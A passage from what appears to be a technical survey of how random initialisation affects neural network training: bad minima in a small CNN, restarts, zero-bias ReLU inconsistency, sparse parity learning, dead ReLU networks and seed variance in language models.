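The same term also makes the predictions good. In the limit of long training, the global neurons compute ridge regression, which penalises complicated functions and so leaves some of the noise unfitted. The local neurons fit what remains with a narrow spike at each training input. A new input rarely falls on a spike, and the root-mean-square effect of the spikes is at most $\sqrt{n(2\rho)^{d-1}}$, which tends to zero as the sample grows.

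The good event requires that the inputs be separated, that ridge regression be accurate, and that the starting weights keep the network close to its kernel. The last two conditions each fail with probability at most $\delta/3$, and the total failure probability is at most $5\delta/6$. The condition on the weights combines versions of Du and colleagues' kernel and gate conditions, and their first-exit argument carries over. Here, though, a local neuron responds to at most one training input, which reduces the bound on its movement by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

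For large enough samples and widths, both the training error and the excess error on new inputs then fall below any chosen level and stay there. The weights also converge to values that fit the training data exactly and still predict well on new inputs. Training takes time of order $n^3$, up to logarithmic factors, and the sufficient width grows as $n^{10}$ in three dimensions.

The numerical example of Park and colleagues shows how extreme their design is. For 1,000 examples in three dimensions, the caps have a radius of about 0.000055. A local neuron has about a 1 in 1.3 billion chance of covering a given training input, and only about 1 neuron in 3.7 billion is global. They therefore computed the infinite-width kernel flow instead of training a network. Among samples with separated inputs, the average late excess error fell from 14.3% of the noise variance at 250 examples to 0.55% at 4,000.

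In the XOR proof, training creates the useful features from an ordinary Gaussian initialisation. Here, the designer builds the local features into the initialisation, which requires knowing the sample size. It is an open question whether training could develop such local features from an initialisation that does not depend on the sample size.

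## Starting weights that are good only sometimes, or almost never

In the theorems so far, random initial weights are good with probability close to one, at least for very wide networks or very large samples. Some training problems have no such guarantee. In one case below, a random start may succeed only half the time, and in another the probability of success falls towards zero as the network gets wider.

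### A bad minimum that can catch half of the starts

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, study a small convolutional network. The input consists of separate patches $z_1,z_2,\dots$, and the same weight vector $w$, the *filter*, acts on every patch:

$$f=\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w\cdot z_j).$$

A teacher network of the same form, with filter $w^*$ and output weights $a^*$, produces the labels. The patches are Gaussian. Gradient descent trains both $w$ and $a$ on the squared loss averaged over all possible inputs. The filters $w$ and $w^*$ have length 1, so only their directions matter.

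Let $\varphi$ be the angle between $w$ and $w^*$. The filter turns at a speed proportional to $(a\cdot a^*)(\pi-\varphi)\sin\varphi$. It turns towards $w^*$ if $a\cdot a^*$ is positive and away from it if $a\cdot a^*$ is negative. The outcome therefore depends on whether $a\cdot a^*$ keeps its sign. With $A$ and $A^*$ for the sums of the two sets of output weights, gradient flow gives

$$2\pi\,\frac{d}{dt}(a\cdot a^*)=-(\pi-1)\,a\cdot a^*+(g(\varphi)-1)\,\|a^*\|^2+A^*(A^*-A),$$

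where $g(\varphi)=(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi$ falls from $\pi$ at 0 degrees to 1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

If $\varphi$ starts below 90 degrees, $a\cdot a^*$ starts positive and $|A|\le|A^*|$, then the last two terms are never negative, so $a\cdot a^*$ stays positive and the network recovers the teacher. If instead $\varphi$ starts above 90 degrees and $a\cdot a^*$ starts negative, the middle term keeps decreasing $a\cdot a^*$. When $A^*$ is small enough, the middle term dominates. The filter then turns until it points directly away from $w^*$, and training ends in a local minimum with a loss of order $\|a^*\|^2$.

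The random start draws the direction of $w$ uniformly and draws $a$ from a ball small enough to guarantee $|A|\le|A^*|$. Reversing the sign of $w$ or $a$ does not change these distributions, so the four sign combinations are equally likely. One of them meets all the conditions for success, so the probability of success is at least $1/4$. For small $A^*$, the opposite combination leads to the bad minimum with high probability.

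Du, Lee and colleagues measured the success rate for patches of six numbers, using 5,000 random starts per setting. The table gives some of their results.

| Number of patches | $(A^*)^2/\lVert a^*\rVert^2=0$ | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The equation explains the first column. If $A^*=0$, the ball has radius zero, so the output weights start at zero. The first step then gives $a\cdot a^*$ the sign of $g(\varphi)-1$, so the outcome depends only on whether the filter starts within 90 degrees of the teacher's. A larger $A^*$ helps because the last term of the equation increases $a\cdot a^*$.

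### What restarts can do

If one random start succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent starts all fail with probability

$$(1-p)^k .$$

With the guaranteed success probability of $p=1/4$, the probability that every start fails drops below 1% after 17 starts, and with $p=1/2$ it does so after seven. The final loss identifies the successful runs, because it is zero at the teacher's weights and large at the bad minimum.

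Du, Lee and colleagues also give a more efficient scheme, which draws one pair $(w,a)$ and trains from all four sign combinations. One of the four runs is certain to succeed, whereas four independent starts, each with success probability $p=1/4$, would all fail 32% of the time.

Restarts would also reduce the widths required by some of the earlier theorems. In the first two-layer regression theorem, the required width grows as $1/\delta^3$. With $\delta=1/2$, seven independent starts all fail with probability at most $1/128$, so at least one succeeds with probability above 99%. Each network can be 125,000 times narrower than the theorem requires for a single start at $\delta=0.01$.

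### Zero biases and kinks that do not move

Restarts help little if $p$ is close to zero. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, prove that this can happen with a standard initialisation. Their network has a single number as its input:

$$f(x)=c+\sum_{i=1}^m w_i\,\sigma(a_ix+b_i).$$

Under He initialisation, $a_i$ has variance 2 and $w_i$ has variance $2/m$. The biases $b_i$ and $c$ start at zero, which is the default in TensorFlow and Keras. Gradient descent trains $a_i$, $w_i$, $b_i$ and $c$.

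The function $f$ is piecewise linear and can bend only at the *kinks* $-b_i/a_i$, where a neuron switches on or off. All the kinks start at zero. Until one of them reaches a data point, the network fits one straight line to the data to the left of zero and another to the data to the right.

Holzmüller and Steinwart give an example with six points:

| $x$ | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
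| $y$ | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

The best straight line on each side is $y=0$, which leaves a mean squared error of 2. A network with six neurons can fit all the points exactly. But if the step size is at most of order $1/m$, gradient descent never gets below an error of 2, with probability at least

$$1-C\,m^{-\gamma}$$

for any $\gamma<1/2$ and a constant $C$ that depends on $\gamma$. Widening the network makes failure more likely.

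The exponent comes from how far the biases can move. The slope of each line depends on about half of the $m$ output weights, which together correct it in a time of order $1/m$. A bias $b_i$ moves at a speed proportional to $w_i$, which is of order $1/\sqrt m$, so in that time it travels a distance of order $m^{-3/2}$. The neuron's kink can reach $x=1$ only if $a_i$ is about that size or smaller. By anti-concentration, this has a probability of order $m^{-3/2}$ for each neuron, and a union bound over the $m$ neurons gives $m^{-1/2}$ for the probability that it happens to any of them.

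This calculation relies on the best line on each side passing through or very near the origin. The network corrects an error in a line's height at zero much more slowly, at a rate that does not grow with the width, so the biases have more time to move. Adding three suitable points to any one-dimensional data set with no input at zero makes the condition hold, so it is less restrictive than it may seem.

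### Width against sample size

The failure also occurs with random samples when the inputs stay away from zero, the best lines for the whole distribution pass through the origin, and the true relationship is not a straight line on each side of zero. In a sample of $n$ points, the fitted lines miss the origin by about $1/\sqrt n$. The proof works for distances up to slightly less than $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width, so $m$ must grow no faster than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some $\varepsilon>0$ as it tends to infinity.

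In this regime the prediction error does not approach the best possible value, no matter how large the sample is, so statisticians call the method *inconsistent*. Larger networks of this kind can approximate the true relationship ever more closely, but gradient descent does not reach the weights that do so.

If some inputs lie close to zero, the theorem covers a narrower range of widths. For example, if the chance that an input lies within $x$ of zero falls as $x^8$, it covers widths that grow as $n^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ between $1/4$ and $3/4$.

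Holzmüller and Steinwart tested the prediction by drawing $n=m^2$ points from the six-point example and repeating each experiment 10,000 times. The share of runs in which any kink reached a data point fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. Stochastic gradient descent with early stopping gave similar results. They also used a two-dimensional data set of 33 points on 11 rays, with widths from 128 to 8,192 and 1,000 runs per width. Kinks reached the data more often than in one dimension, but the share still fell as width increased.

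### The repair, and the wide-network theorems

The regression theorem for wide ReLU networks assumes that no two inputs are parallel. One-dimensional inputs without a bias are all parallel, so the theorem does not apply here. While no kink reaches the data, the outputs on all the training points depend on only four numbers, the slope and height of each line, so the tangent kernel has rank four. With six data points, its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ is zero at every width, and the width the theorem requires, which is proportional to $1/\lambda_0^4$, is infinite.

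Random starting biases remove the obstacle. Drawing $b_i$ from the same Gaussian as $a_i$ spreads the kinks along the line, so a wide network starts with kinks between the data points. Using these biases is equivalent to replacing each input $x$ with the vector $(x,1)$, which rules out parallel inputs, as in the deep-network theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues. The convergence theorem then applies if the inputs are normalized to length 1 and the network uses the theorem's scaling.

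The repair does not make the required width small. In the six-point example, $(2,1)$ and $(3,1)$ are only about eight degrees apart, so $\lambda_0$ is at most 0.027. Holzmüller and Steinwart also leave open whether the repaired network predicts well.

### Sparse parities: width as a number of tries

In a *sparse parity* problem, each input is a list of $d$ random signs, and the label is the product of the signs at $r$ hidden positions, which the learner has to find. A partly correct guess gives no feedback, because the product of the signs at any other set of positions is uncorrelated with the label.

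Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, analyse two-layer ReLU networks that learn parities from a limited sample. Each neuron starts with weight 1 at $s$ random positions and 0 elsewhere. For $s$ well above $r$, a neuron is *good* if its positions include all the relevant ones. This has probability

$$q=\frac{s(s-1)\cdots(s-r+1)}{d(d-1)\cdots(d-r+1)}\ \approx\ \Big(\frac sd\Big)^r .$$

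If the neurons are independent, at least one of $m$ is good with probability

$$1-(1-q)^m .$$

This is the restart formula with the tries inside a single network.

A good neuron's first gradient identifies the hidden relevant positions, because its expected value is the same at each of them and smaller everywhere else, by a factor of at least $s/(4r)$. If a neuron lacks two or more relevant positions, its expected gradient is zero. In the proof, the first step replaces the starting weights with a multiple of the gradient, and negative biases then switch off the bad neurons. The output layer only has to combine the good ones, which is a convex problem. Most neurons can therefore be useless, as with the aligned neurons in the XOR data.

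A sparser start (smaller $s$) requires more neurons but fewer examples. For $d=50$ and $r=4$, setting $s=41$ gives $q=0.44$, and eight neurons include a good one with probability 99%. Setting $s=21$ lowers $q$ to 0.026, and reaching the same probability takes 175 neurons. However, the number of examples needed to detect the signal grows as $s^{r-1}$, so $s=21$ needs about a seventh as many as $s=41$. The full proof requires enough good neurons for each of several bias values, which by its conservative count takes about 275,000 neurons at $s=21$ and a failure probability of 1%.

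When the starting weights are very sparse, with $s=2$, no neuron can cover all four relevant positions. A good neuron here is one whose two starting positions are both relevant, and it must still learn the other two. Edelman and colleagues prove that one gradient step can produce a suitable subnetwork from such neurons, but they do not prove that training the full network succeeds.

| Width | Chance of a good neuron, $s=21$ | Chance of a good neuron, $s=2$ |
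|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 5% |
| 100 | 93% | 39% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 99.3% |

Edelman and colleagues ran about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000, samples of 100 to a million examples, and 50 random starts per setting. They used an ordinary dense start and the sparse start with $s=2$. Wider networks succeeded more often in every setting, apart from differences small enough to be chance. At some sample sizes, increasing the width raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The sparse start improved the results further when the network was wide.

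They also tested whether particular neurons were responsible. They trained a network of width 100, kept the five neurons with the largest final weights, and reset these to their starting values. The five quickly learned the task when trained alone with new random batches, but most random groups of five did not.

No starting distribution avoids the cost of the search altogether. For gradient descent with small adversarial errors in the gradients, Edelman and colleagues prove that there is always some parity for which the chance of learning anything is at most

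$$\frac{2\times\text{number of weights}\times\text{number of steps}}{\tau^2\binom dr},$$

where $\tau$ is the size of the errors. Since it takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples to estimate a gradient to accuracy $\tau$, more data, a larger network, more steps and more luck can partly replace one another.

### Where the picture of tries breaks down

With unlimited data, extra neurons act less like extra tries. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on parities with $d$ up to 30 and $r$ up to 4, using fresh examples at every step and 15 combinations of architecture and activation function. In every setting, at least 20% of 25 random starts solved the problem at one or more of the four step sizes tried.

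Barak and colleagues found evidence that training is not a random search. None of a million runs succeeded early, though a random search would have succeeded almost at once in some of them. In a separate test with 1,000 runs per width and widths up to three million, the training time levelled off as the width increased. A random search would have taken about a tenth of the time with ten times as many neurons. Extra width helped mainly by removing the slowest runs.

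Their explanation is that a typical neuron's gradient already contains a weak signal about the relevant positions, and training gradually amplifies it. With fresh data the signal keeps accumulating, so no neuron has to start with an unusually strong one. A limited sample can hide a weak signal, so neurons that start with a stronger one matter more.

Starting weights still matter even when training uses fresh data. Barak and colleagues found that repeated runs from the same starting weights took similar times to train despite different random batches, while training times varied much more between different starting weights.

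### ReLU networks that start switched off

A deep ReLU network can also fail before training begins. If every neuron in one layer outputs zero for every training input, the network gives the same output for all of them. No gradient passes back through that layer, so gradient descent can't change the earlier layers. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls such a network *dead*.

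A short calculation bounds the probability. Take $L$ hidden layers of width $m$, with zero biases and weights that are equally likely to be positive or negative. For one fixed input that has reached a layer, each neuron is off with probability $1/2$, so the whole layer is off with probability $2^{-m}$. The signal dies somewhere along the way with probability

$$1-(1-2^{-m})^L\ \le\ L\,2^{-m}.$$

A network that is dead on all the data is also dead on this input, so the chance of being dead on this input is an upper bound on the chance of being dead on all the data. At depth 50, this bound is 80% for width 5, about 5% for width 10 and 0.005% for width 20. Thirteen neurons per layer are enough to bring it below 1%, whereas keeping the signal's length stable requires a width proportional to the depth.

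At a fixed width, however, a deep enough network is almost certain to start dead. All $m^2$ weights between two hidden layers are negative with probability $2^{-m^2}$, and the second layer is then off for every input. The probability that the network contains such a layer approaches one as layers are added. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) recounts a proof by Lu and colleagues that symmetric starting distributions lead to dead networks in this limit and that asymmetric ones can prevent it.

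*A Weight Initialization Based on the Linear Product Structure for Neural Networks* (2021) analyses a scheme that redraws some of the weights over many rounds, and proves that the chance of a dead network tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. In the experiments of *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023), another modified distribution, called RAAI, greatly reduced the number of dead networks but did not eliminate them.

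Single inactive neurons are far more common than dead networks. For two inputs 60 degrees apart, a third of the neurons are off for both, but a wide network can fit the two labels with the others. Inactive neurons matter more if reaching the lowest possible error requires every neuron. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that stochastic gradient descent and the related optimiser Adam fail to reach a global minimum in a class of deep ReLU networks. One step of the proof shows that a random start is likely to have more than a few inactive neurons in the first layer.

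### Variation across random seeds

Recent measurements show that training outcomes can depend on chance in language models too. Researchers usually repeat a training run with a different *random seed*, the number that determines the run's random choices. The seed often sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so, unlike Barak and colleagues' test, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of initialisation.

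Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance on some tasks is bimodal across seeds, with some runs doing well and others badly. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, grammatical generalisation, and applying a learned rule to longer inputs. Larger models were more likely to do well. If researchers train only one model of each size, a gradual change in this probability can look like a sudden new ability. For example, if 30% of small models and 70% of larger ones succeed, 49% of such comparisons will pair a small model that fails with a larger one that succeeds.

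The timing varies too. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. Ten starts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Even if all ten acquired an ability, the true rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

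Models that differ only in their random seed can become less alike during part of training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of such models. After a short initial phase, the models quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, while the smallest never did so. The models also agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.
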